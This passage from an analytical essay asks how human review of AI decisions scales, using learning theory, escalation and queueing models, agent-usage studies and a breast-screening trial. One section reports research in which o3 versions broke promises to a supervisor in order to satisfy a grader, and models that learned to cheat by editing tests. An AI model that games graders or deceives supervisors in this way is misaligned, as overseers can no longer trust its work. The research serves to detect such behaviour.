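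An operator who wants to minimise the combined cost of reviews and mistakes should use the third policy or something close to it. If one review costs c and the worst decision costs ρ, the combined cost is cm + ρN/√m, which is lowest when m = (ρN/2c)^(2/3). If c and ρ are both $1, the best number of reviews for a million decisions is about 6,300, and the combined cost is 1.9 cents per decision. For 100 million decisions, the best number is about 136,000, and the combined cost falls to 0.4 cents per decision. The argument for affordable review holds here, because review spending and harm per decision both fall as volume grows.

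If the operator can accept only a fixed total loss, H, however, the number of reviews needed grows with the square of volume, because setting N/√m equal to H gives m = (N/H)². If H is 10,000, the operator needs 10,000 reviews for a million decisions and a million reviews for ten million. At 100 million decisions, people would have to review every one, and beyond that even full review would not be enough.

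No learning method can avoid this in the worst case. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove in *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006) that for any method there is some problem on which m reviews leave a regret of at least 0.14 × N/√m. Their proof uses two almost equally good options. Suppose a system chooses between two standard replies that are right 50.25% and 49.75% of the time. After 10,000 reviews, any method still has at least a 28% chance of choosing the worse reply. Over a million decisions, that adds about 1,400 mistakes on average.

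Easier problems need far fewer reviews. If one rule is perfect, as in the insurer's case, R(m) stays at ten however large m is, so the average loss with 10,000 reviews is at most 0.001 instead of 0.01. When no rule is perfect, it helps to concentrate reviews on decisions where the rules disagree. Castro and colleagues calculate the lowest chance of review that preserves the usual guarantee for full feedback. The chance is 100% if the rules are evenly split, about 36% if 90% of the weight is behind one answer, and about 4% if 99% is.

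The number of reviews this takes depends on how far the best rule's error rate is below the others'. If the gap is at least Δ, N decisions require roughly √N/Δ² reviews. With a gap of ten percentage points, that is about 100,000 reviews for a million decisions and a million reviews for 100 million, so the review rate falls from 10% to 1%. In the worst case, the method has to review a constant share of decisions to keep its guarantee. But operators don't need to know in advance how hard their problem is, because the method reviews fewer decisions as the rules agree more.

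All these results assume that each verdict arrives before the next decision, so any loss from latency comes on top of the figures above.

### Getting the right answer before acting

So far, reviewers have judged decisions after the system acted. If a reviewer gives the right answer beforehand, the system can act on it as well as learn from it. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (Russo, Celli and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much this helps. Its example is a platform that must decide whether to flag each post as harmful, but can send only a limited number to expert reviewers.

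Suppose the system has j options for each decision and learns only from the m decisions that people review. Russo and colleagues prove that its regret is at most the smaller of these two amounts:

- 2N × √(2 ln j / m)
- 2N² × ln j / m²

The first bound has the same form as the one for reviews after the fact, and shrinks with the square root of m, the number of reviews. The second shrinks with the square of m. For a million decisions, ten options and 100,000 reviews, the first bound is about 13,600 and the second about 460. With fewer than about 10,500 reviews in this example, the second bound is larger than the first, so getting the answer in advance does not improve the guarantee.

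Answering a tenth of the decisions in advance can reduce the bound by 97% because regret compares the system with the best single option, such as leaving every post up. On a reviewed decision, the system does whatever is best for that post, so it sometimes does better than the single option, which offsets mistakes elsewhere. The system gains a lot this way if the single option is often wrong. When that option is rarely wrong, the system gains little but quickly learns to choose the same option.

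The timing of reviews also affects how their number grows. To keep worst-case regret to the order of √N over N decisions, people have to review a constant share of decisions if they review them afterwards, but only about N^(3/4), ignoring constants, if they review them beforehand. That is about 32,000 reviews for a million decisions and a million for 100 million, so the review rate falls from 3.2% to 1%. Russo and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate of growth.

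Sometimes an operator eventually learns how every option would have turned out, even without a review. For example, a firm that forecasts prices can score all its forecasting methods once the price is known. In that case, having 100,000 answers in advance lowers the bound from about 1,520 to 23.

These results make approvals look more valuable than if each one protected only a single decision. But they compare the system with a crude policy, such as leaving every post up, and a platform that makes only 460 more mistakes than that policy could still make a great many. The theorem also requires reviewers to pick the best option every time, and the system has to wait for their answer.

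### When a mistake cannot be undone

The learning methods above improve partly by making mistakes, which is unacceptable if one mistake can cause irreparable harm. Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". A system must choose between two actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, without knowing which is which. For example, an agent might find two unlabelled scripts on a server, one that backs up the customer database and one that erases it. It can't safely try either, and good work later can't make up for the wrong choice.

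Some learning theory avoids the problem of irreversible harm by judging a system only from the position it has already reached. A system that ends up in Hell then counts as doing well, because every action there is equally good. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the system with a mentor who starts from the same place, so the system has very large regret if it goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven.

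The system can also use the mentor to avoid catastrophe, by referring decisions to the mentor and doing what the mentor would do. To be useful at high volume, it has to refer a falling share of decisions. It also has to keep the total chance of catastrophe low, as well as the average per decision, to be safe. A one in 1,000 chance per decision looks low, but over a million decisions it makes catastrophe practically certain. Keeping the total chance to 1% would require an average of about one in 100 million per decision.

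Their solution is for the system to ask when a situation is unlike any it has asked about before. It works as follows:

1. A learning method of the kind described above proposes an action.
2. The system looks for a similar past situation in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If it finds one, it takes the action.
4. If not, it asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do and remembers the answer.

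The system also sends the mentor a random sample of familiar situations, so that the learning method keeps improving. These random queries limit how often the system departs from what the mentor would do, and the familiarity check limits how much harm each departure can do. Multiplying the two limits gives a bound on the total harm.

Each situation must correspond to a list of n numbers, such as the size and density of a spot on an X-ray, so that the system can measure similarity. Plaut and colleagues prove that about N^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) questions are enough for the chance of catastrophe to exceed the mentor's by only an amount of order N^(−1/(2n+2)), which falls to zero as N grows.

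If each situation is described by one number, the system sends the mentor about 32,000 questions over a million decisions. It treats situations as familiar if they differ by less than 0.001. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it departs from the mentor about 32 times, and each departure adds at most 0.001 to the chance of catastrophe, for a total of at most about 3%.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the description gets longer. At any volume, the share of decisions sent to the mentor happens to equal the bound on the extra chance of catastrophe, so each percentage in the table gives both.

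| Numbers in the description (n) | Questions at 1 million decisions | Share asked and extra risk at 1 million | Share asked and extra risk at 100 million | Decisions needed to bring both down to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3.2% | 1% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% | 4.6% | 10¹² |
| 5 | 316,000 | 32% | 22% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 530,000 | 53% | 43% | 10⁴⁴ |

The cause is the number of examples needed to make every situation familiar. With examples 0.1 apart, covering a line one unit long takes about ten, a square with sides that long takes about 100, and a ten-dimensional cube takes about ten billion. Describing a programming agent's situation would probably take many more than ten numbers.

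The number of questions grows more slowly than volume, as it must for review to stay affordable. But when each situation is described by ten numbers, a hundredfold rise in volume still means about 81 times as many questions, and the guaranteed level of safety is poor at any volume a real system could reach. Plaut and colleagues suggest that the system could start with a record of past cases so that it wouldn't have to cover the whole range of situations by asking, which could improve the bounds significantly.

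The system must also be useful, since it could avoid catastrophe by doing nothing. Plaut and colleagues prove that their algorithm's average reward approaches the mentor's as the number of decisions grows, without anyone ever resetting the system to a safe starting point. They believe this is the first such result for an unlimited number of possible situations.

### What the guarantee assumes

The mentor has to be safe, because the theorem bounds only the risk the system adds to the mentor's own. A mentor who often causes catastrophes would train a system that does the same. In an earlier paper on the problem, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no mentor for it is almost always safe.

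Similar situations must also call for similar actions. More exactly, if the system follows advice that the mentor gave for another situation, the added risk must be at most some constant times the distance between the two situations. Computer commands can violate this badly, because changing one character can turn a command that deletes temporary files into one that deletes everything. Plaut and colleagues would answer that a good description places those two commands far apart. The system must measure these distances perfectly, even though it doesn't need to have the description itself. That amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has yet built.

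The last major assumption is that the mentor follows a fixed policy from a known set that is simple enough to learn from when mistakes are recoverable. The 2024 paper shows that if the mentor's policy can instead be arbitrarily complicated, any system that asks about a shrinking share of decisions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would.

The proof divides the range of situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is which in one section doesn't help identify the safe action in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million decisions, and the system asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections never get a question, so the system has to guess there and is wrong about half the time, which leads to about 450,000 risky actions. If each adds an average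 risk of catastrophe of one in 40,000, the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is less than one in 70,000.

Similar situations do call for similar actions in this example, so similarity alone is not enough, and neither is a simple policy alone. The same paper shows that without the similarity assumption, a single departure from the mentor could be fatal, and no system that consults the mentor on a shrinking share of decisions can reliably avoid every departure.

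Given these results, it is risky to rely on a system to ask for help before every irreversible action. Operators may do better by making such actions impossible, or by using rules and risk scores to flag known dangers.

### Neural networks

Like Christiano's bound, the bound for learning from a sample gives no usable guarantee for a large neural network, because nobody has proved a useful value of R(m) for one. Operators therefore have to measure how much a network improves after 1,000 or 10,000 corrections, and check that the corrections have not made it worse at something else.

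Another problem with the algorithm that asks for help is that it keeps a weight for every rule it might follow. When the set of possible rules is infinite, it uses a finite selection that approximates the set, but this selection can be enormous. For a million decisions and a set of rules with a VC dimension of ten (a measure of how flexible the set is), the known upper limit on the selection's size is about 10⁷⁶ rules. Plaut and colleagues concede that their algorithm is "not ready for practical usage".

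The theorems are still a useful guide to what operators can expect in favourable conditions. It would be unwise to assume that a neural network will need fewer reviews than a simple learner with perfect verdicts needs in the worst case. It might need fewer if the problem is easy or the network has already learned most of what it needs, but the operator would need evidence for that.

### Systems that learn to please the grader

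In the theorems, a verdict correctly measures loss, so a system that learns to win approval also learns to behave well. Real verdicts can be wrong, and a system may learn to seek approval even when doing so conflicts with what people want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). They work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

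Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a system that seeks approval and one that tries to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The grader is the process that scores a system's outputs, for instance during training. To detect reward-seeking, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) changed what models believed about the grader and checked whether their behaviour changed too.

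Two copies of a model were trained on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. None of the documents showed an AI system acting on the preferences, so the models could not copy an example.

Each copy then took a test in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. The researchers ran the test on early and late versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a training run for capabilities only, with no safety training.

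| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In one example, the late version recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a serious failure, but reasoned that the grader would check only whether the code passed its tests. It then made the promise and broke it. The effect was also small early in training and large later in a second test, which put models under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator.

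Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. They set the grader's preference against that of users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided more with the grader as training went on, while their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less. But of the four sets examined most closely, two showed a clear rise and the other two gave mixed results.

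To check that the method measures what it should, they trained three models to please a known party. The method identified the right party in most tests, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks, perhaps because the training had not fully worked. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. The grader's influence on coding style rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in one of these, but only from 2 to 15 in the other.

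The o3 results come from a single training run of one family of models, so other runs may differ. They also concern versions without safety training, so they do not show how often the released o3 broke promises. Most of the tasks were short programming exercises, unlike the long projects that agents now carry out. The researchers compared only a few parties, so something they did not measure, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might influence behaviour more than the grader does. Training on invented documents could also have changed the models in unintended ways.

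The experiment also differs from the kind of review this argument relies on, because its grader was an automated process that scored outputs during large-scale training. An operator who audits 1,000 decisions and then rewrites an instruction or withdraws a feature puts much less pressure on the system to learn what reviewers like. The risk that it will learn this is greater if the operator feeds reviewers' verdicts back into training, as the mathematics of online learning assumes. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may then change only the system's estimate of what the grader rewards, without stopping it from seeking approval.

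Unpredictable random audits give some protection even against a system that optimises only for approval, provided that it predicts reviewers will notice bad behaviour. If it has learned that reviewers accept a certain kind of mistake, more training on their verdicts could make that mistake more common.

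## Finding the decisions that need individual review

The argument's fourth premise is that few decisions could do grave harm on their own, and that those few can be recognised. Operators can choose which decisions to escalate by applying fixed rules about types of action, by setting a threshold on a risk score, or by relying on the AI system to ask for review.

### Rules, scores and requests

A fixed rule escalates every action of a certain type, such as deleting a database or paying out more than $10,000. Rules cost little to apply and are easy to audit, but they treat actions of the same form alike, whether harmless or dangerous. If a rule escalates every command to run a program, people have to review many harmless ones, but if it exempts those commands, dangerous ones go through without review. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, therefore uses a model that can open the program file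 before determining whether to escalate the command.

With a risk score, the operator can treat two actions of the same type differently. The score estimates how likely a decision is to be wrong, and the operator escalates it if:

**probability of an error × loss from an error > cost of a review**

Under Chow's rule, an operator escalates a decision to a human reviewer when the expected cost of an error is higher than the cost of a review. The rule is named after the engineer C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters and could reject the ones they were unsure of. If a review costs $5 and an error costs $50, the operator should escalate any decision with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. This assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only 80%, the threshold rises to 12.5%, because each review prevents less harm on average.

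The threshold is tiny when an error would do grave harm. If an error costs $1 million, a $5 review is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error exceeds five in a million. Showing that a group of decisions has an error rate below that would take about 600,000 random reviews with no errors, so few operators could rely on a score to exempt such decisions from review. For the gravest actions, Chow's rule therefore amounts to a fixed rule of escalating every decision.

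The AI system can also ask for help. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupt it. But it stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The theoretical guarantees for systems that ask for help hold only if the system can perfectly detect unfamiliar situations, which no real system can do.

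Asking a person to decide may not produce an independent judgement either. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts worked on a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. If there were two options each time, analysts who ignored the agent would have agreed with it about half the time. The judgement calls in the trial had more than one reasonable answer, so people might resist more if an agent proposed something plainly dangerous.

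### How many actions are irreversible

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy gives a rough idea of how common irreversible decisions are. It randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. A tool call is one use of a tool, such as running a program or sending a message, so it corresponds closely to one decision. Claude read each call in context and judged how risky it was, whether it was reversible and whether a person was involved.

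Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, with a higher share for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code (87%), than for complex ones, such as writing a compiler (67%). Anthropic suggests this is because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

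The 73% figure for human involvement is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Having a human "in the loop" also doesn't necessarily mean that anyone reviewed the action. But customers may check the work later in ways Anthropic can't see. The group of calls with the highest average risk score involved hiding code that steals access keys inside ordinary-looking features, and Anthropic believes many such calls were security evaluations. The sample covers only one company's models, in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half the calls were for software engineering.

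The most serious limitation for the fourth premise is that Claude judged each call separately. Suppose an agent deletes a backup in one call and overwrites the original file in another. A check on single actions could clear both, because each looks reversible as long as the other copy exists, but together they destroy the data.

Some irreversible actions do little harm. The 0.8% would include sending a slightly clumsy email, for example, so the share of decisions that could do grave harm may be well below 0.8%, though the study doesn't measure it. Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records had one of the highest average risk scores, 4.4 out of 10, but a rule that flags only deletions and payments would miss it.

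Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) examines how people and agents divided the work in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. It gives no new figure for irreversible actions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. One instruction led to about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. Novices' instructions typically led to about five actions and experts' to about 12, so experts let the agent do more between check-ins.

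### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users also approve fewer actions individually. In the autonomy study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Yet experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work Claude does from a user's message until it stops.

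Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong. It argues that a legal requirement to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. But it acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. Many interruptions also had little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

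Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the way agents are currently designed impedes effective oversight, and that extended use of AI weakens the skills people need to provide it. If they are right, a user who has stopped approving each action may become worse at noticing when to interrupt.

Interrupting works for mistakes that take time to do harm or that someone can undo, but not for a payment that leaves the account within a second. An operator who lets experienced staff supervise by watching still needs to require approval before such actions.

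### What escalation costs

If a system takes a million actions a day and escalates 0.8% of them, people must review 8,000 actions a day. If each review takes five minutes, that is about 667 hours of work, or about 83 people working eight-hour shifts.

That assumes perfect sorting. Suppose a sorter, meaning any rule or model that picks decisions for review, catches all 8,000 irreversible actions but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 992,000. This adds 9,920 reviews, and the operator needs 187 people. More than half of the flagged actions don't need review.

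| Actions a day | Irreversible actions | Other actions wrongly flagged | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 8,000 | 9,920 | 187 |
| 10 million | 80,000 | 99,200 | 1,867 |
| 100 million | 800,000 | 992,000 | 18,667 |

Both kinds of escalation grow in proportion to volume as long as the percentages stay the same. Escalating only the gravest actions reduces the work less than their rarity suggests. If one action in 100,000 could do grave harm, a million actions a day would include only ten such actions. But a sorter that wrongly flags 1% of the others would also send reviewers about 10,000 harmless actions a day, or about 1,000 for each dangerous one.

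For escalations to grow only with the square root of volume, the flagged share in the example would have to fall from 1.8% at a million actions a day to 0.18% at a hundred million. A more accurate sorter would help, but irreversible actions alone make up 0.8% of all actions, so the operator would also have to reduce that share or stop reviewing some of them individually.

One way to reduce the number of decisions that need individual review is to make actions reversible. An email system can hold each message for an hour so that someone can cancel it, and a database can keep deleted records for a month. A person can also approve a whole class of actions at once, such as refunds below $20 that follow a set template. When Cursor's model blocks an action, it sends the agent an explanation, which the agent can often use to proceed another way without sending the user another approval request.

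These measures could reduce the flagged share considerably, but each is a single improvement, and the share has to keep falling as long as volume grows. It could even rise if, as Anthropic expects, agents spread into fields where mistakes do more harm than a software bug. Anthropic's study covers too short a period to show whether the share of irreversible actions is rising or falling, so the fourth premise's claim of "few" remains unproven in the sense the argument needs.

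### When reviewers are busy

Escalated actions wait for a reviewer, and the wait rises steeply as reviewers approach full capacity. Suppose one reviewer can handle 12 cases an hour on average. If cases arrive at random times and vary in length, the standard queueing formula gives an average time from escalation to verdict of 1/(12 − a) hours, where a is the number of arrivals per hour. The average is ten minutes at six arrivals an hour, an hour at 11, and ten hours at 11.9. Above 12, the backlog grows for as long as the overload lasts.

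A large team that shares one queue has shorter waits for the same workload per person, but it still needs spare capacity. The 83 people in the example can complete 7,968 reviews a day, so if 8,000 cases arrived each day, the backlog would grow by 32 cases a day.

*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for human input. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even the company's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

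Chow's rule treats the cost of a review as fixed, but if reviewers are busy, each extra case also delays others. Research on "learning to defer" studies how an AI system can learn which cases to hand to an expert. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, add the queue to this problem. In their model, a language model answers each query with a confidence level, for instance the number of times it reaches the same answer in repeated attempts. The system then either accepts the answer or defers the query to an expert. The best policy is to defer when:

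**probability of an error × loss from an error > cost of a review + cost of the extra delay**

The threshold therefore changes with the backlog. Suppose an error costs $50, a review costs $5, each waiting query costs ten cents a round, and experts have an even chance of completing one query in each round. If no more queries arrive, the formulas of Saketos and colleagues give these thresholds:

| Queries already waiting | Cost of deferring one more | Defer if the answer's chance of being right is below |
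|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5.10 | 90% |
| 50 | $15.10 | 70% |
| 100 | $25.10 | 50% |

The system defers an answer that has an 80% chance of being right when the queue is empty, but accepts the same answer when 50 queries are waiting. This is sensible for low-stakes decisions, since one more mistake may do less harm than making everyone wait. It would be dangerous for irreversible decisions, because in the model the system must accept the answer if the queue is full, whereas an agent about to delete a database should stop and wait.

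The system also has to learn how reliable each confidence level is, and it gets feedback on an answer only if it defers the query to an expert. Suppose answers at one level are right 70% of the time. There is a 34% chance that the first three answers experts review will all be right. A system that relied on those three reviews would estimate the level's accuracy at 100%, stop deferring those queries and never get the evidence to correct its estimate.

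To avoid this, Saketos and colleagues' algorithm assumes the lowest accuracy reasonably compatible with the evidence. Over 50,000 queries, three right answers out of three would count as an accuracy of about 1%. The system would treat a confidence level as 90% reliable only after about 125 right answers in a row. They prove that the extra cost of learning grows at most roughly with the square root of the number of queries, or only with the logarithm if every confidence level is clearly above or below the threshold.

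These bounds compare the system with the best policy for the same queue, which may itself defer a constant share of queries. The total cost of review can therefore still grow in proportion to the number of queries, even if the system learns to defer efficiently. In tests on mathematics and medical exam questions, the system had to take the queue into account to get good results when queries arrived faster than experts could handle them. Doing so made no difference when experts could always finish one query before the next arrived. The model assumes that experts are never wrong and that the accuracy at each confidence level never changes.

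Experts also get tired, so *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a reviewer's accuracy as varying with the number of cases they have already handled, and sets upper and lower limits on their workload. Reid and colleagues also advise setting a maximum load per reviewer. This limit protects the quality of each review, but the operator must decide in advance what happens to cases above it. It is safer to hold irreversible actions and cheaper to let minor ones through.

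Operators can also change the order of the queue. Arslan (2026), in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, simulated a disaster in which AI agents allocated hospital beds and AI auditors checked their decisions. The patients came in pairs that differed only in one irrelevant characteristic, such as nationality or religion, so different outcomes within a pair meant the decision was biased. The auditors reviewed all the biased cases when they could check every decision, but only 65.6% of them when they were limited to one review per time step and took cases in order of arrival.

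Arslan then ran the same episodes with the same capacity, but put the riskier decisions first. These were refusals and decisions whose stated reasons mentioned a protected characteristic. Coverage rose to 91.7%. The auditors caught 79.2% of biased cases, up from 56.2%, although a difference that large could plausibly be due to chance.

The experiment was small, since the percentages are consistent with 21 of 32 biased cases before the change and 22 of 24 after it. It used one fairly old model, GPT-4o-mini, and no human reviewers. Still, the result makes sense, because reordering a queue moves limited reviews to the cases where they are most useful. Reordering doesn't add reviews, though, and if the overload continues, the cases at the back may never reach a reviewer.

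### A randomised trial of triage

Breast screening provides better evidence about triage, because researchers can eventually find out which cancers it missed. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to one in which AI software scored each mammogram for risk and sent it to one or two radiologists. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images.

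*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the reading workload and the cancers that screening found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) added the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number in each group.

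| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found by screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI-supported screening, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same rate of false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the researchers' goal of showing that AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse on this measure, but it does not establish that it was better.

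The screening trial is informative about reviewing low-stakes AI decisions, even though a missed cancer can be fatal. Cancer was about as rare among these women as irreversible actions were in Anthropic's sample, at well under 1%. Reviewers' time was scarce, and the trial used a risk score to allocate it. Most importantly, the researchers followed every woman for two years, so they could count cancers that both the software and the radiologists had missed. Few operators of AI agents have such an independent record of their mistakes.

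The trial tested triage and the marks on the images together, so we can't tell how many of the extra cancers the radiologists found because of each. Every woman's mammogram also had at least one human reader, with an average of 1.15 readings per woman in the AI group and 2.07 in the other group. Reducing the AI group's average to one would have saved about 52% of readings compared with the other group, and the cost would still grow in proportion to the number of women. The trial supports using a score to decide which cases get extra attention, but it did not test leaving most cases without any human review.

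### Why some reviews must stay random

An operator who reviews only what a sorter flags can count its false alarms but not its misses. Counting only false alarms can be misleading. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a retrospective study, compared two versions of a model that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. In the MASAI trial, two readers examined a mammogram only if it scored 10. The older version gave a 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer version to 93.5%.

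The new version was clearly better on the cancers that radiologists were already finding. But it did no better on interval cancers, which screening had missed. The older version gave the top score to 45.0% of them, and the newer one to 44.5%.

Not all interval cancers are mistakes by the reader. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers, and radiologists could see signs of cancer in only 37. Some of the others may have been impossible to detect at the time. An operator would still need to know that more than half of the interval cancers fell outside the top-scoring group.

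Every way of picking decisions for review can miss some that need it. A fixed rule misses dangerous actions it doesn't mention, and an AI system won't flag a danger it fails to recognise. The algorithm of Saketos and colleagues is set to be cautious at first, but once it has classed answers at a given confidence level as reliable, it may stop deferring them to an expert. If those answers later became less accurate, no expert would see the new mistakes.

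Random reviews of unflagged decisions can reveal such misses. Suppose the sorter in the earlier example misses 800 of the 8,000 irreversible actions. The operator's records of flagged actions would not show this. Among the roughly 983,000 unflagged actions, about one in 1,200 is a miss, so a random sample of 3,700 has a 95% chance of including at least one. At five minutes each, those reviews take about 308 hours. An operator could spread them over a month and repeat them after each major update.

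Showing that a sorter misses very little takes many more reviews. To show with the same confidence that it missed fewer than 100 irreversible actions on a given day, reviewers would need to read about 29,500 randomly chosen unflagged actions from that day and find no irreversible ones.

Stratified sampling by risk score can make these random reviews more productive. Reviewers might check one in 100 of the actions just below the threshold and one in 10,000 of those with the lowest scores. To estimate the total number of misses, the operator counts each miss found in the first group as 100 and each miss found in the second as 10,000. This works only if every action has some chance of review, including those the sorter rates as completely safe.

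## Why the cost of one review can rise

The argument's fifth premise is that one review takes at most a fixed amount of time, even as AI systems take on longer and more intricate work. In most of the examples so far, a review takes two or five minutes. This is plausible for a refund or a social media post, but a colleague might need hours to check a day's programming properly.

### A budget for each action

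Shlegeris argues that people could understand almost any single action of an AI system if they had enough time. He expects this to be true even of dangerous actions by the first AI systems that transform society, because those systems may not be much smarter than people. But a project that oversees many actions has to divide its human labour among them, and the amount each action gets determines how subtle a problem reviewers can catch.

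A team of five has about 40 hours a day for reviews. If it reviews 1,200 actions a day, it can spend two minutes on each. That is long enough to notice that a program sends customers' passwords to an outside address, but probably not that it accepts expired passwords under one rare combination of settings. If the team reviews ten actions a day, it has four hours for each and might find both faults.

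The drawback of longer reviews is a smaller sample. Measuring a 5% error rate to within one percentage point takes 1,900 reviews. That is 63 hours of work at two minutes per review, but 7,600 hours, or almost four years for one person, at four hours per review.

Review can stay affordable as volume grows even if the cost of one review, c, has no ceiling. If the number of reviews grows in proportion to N^a and c in proportion to N^b, where N is the volume of decisions, total cost grows in proportion to N^(a+b), which is slower than volume as long as a + b is less than 1. Suppose volume rises a hundredfold while the time per review rises from two minutes to an hour. An operator who always does 1,000 reviews then pays 30 times as much, so the cost per decision still falls. An operator whose number of reviews grows with the square root of volume pays 300 times as much, so the cost per decision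 triples.

### Larger units of work

A system can make more decisions without each one becoming harder to review, but in software people have been giving AI systems both more work and larger tasks. Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half over seven months, while people increasingly used the agent for whole tasks, such as deploying software or analysing data. By comparing tasks with freelance job postings, Anthropic estimated that the value of the typical task rose by about 25%. This is only indirect evidence about the cost of one review, because a more valuable task does not necessarily take longer to check.

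The amount of code has grown much faster. Anthropic's average daily code volume per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was over 45 times the 2024 average, according to the company's October stock-market filing, as reported by Amplifying (2026), a website that tracks coding agents. If each engineer spent 20 minutes a day reading colleagues' code in 2024, reading the same share at the same speed would now take each engineer at least 15 hours a day.

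A large change can also take disproportionately long to review, because the reviewer has to consider how its parts affect one another. Ten parts form 45 pairs, and 100 parts form 4,950. The table compares reviewing a single large change with reviewing the same work split into ten pieces, assuming one minute for each part and ten seconds for each pair.

| | One change with 100 parts | Ten changes with 10 parts each |
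|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 1 | 10 |
| Time per review | 15.4 hours | 17.5 minutes |
| Total time | 15.4 hours | 2.9 hours |
| Pairs checked | 4,950 | 450 |

Splitting the work into pieces reduces c by 98%, and total time falls by 81% even with ten times as many reviews. But nobody checks the 4,500 pairs of parts that are split between different pieces. One piece might record prices in cents while another reads them as dollars, and a reviewer who saw either piece alone would be right to approve it.

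In well-designed software, most parts do not affect one another, so a reviewer doesn't have to check most pairs of parts together and loses less by dividing the work. Coding agents don't always maintain such a design. One developer described an agent that made an important technical decision in one part of a project, forgot it hours later and made a different one elsewhere, producing a "hodgepodge".

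### What developers check and what they skip

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews of about an hour each with that developer and 16 others in July and August 2025. Most of the 17 had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 used agents daily. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

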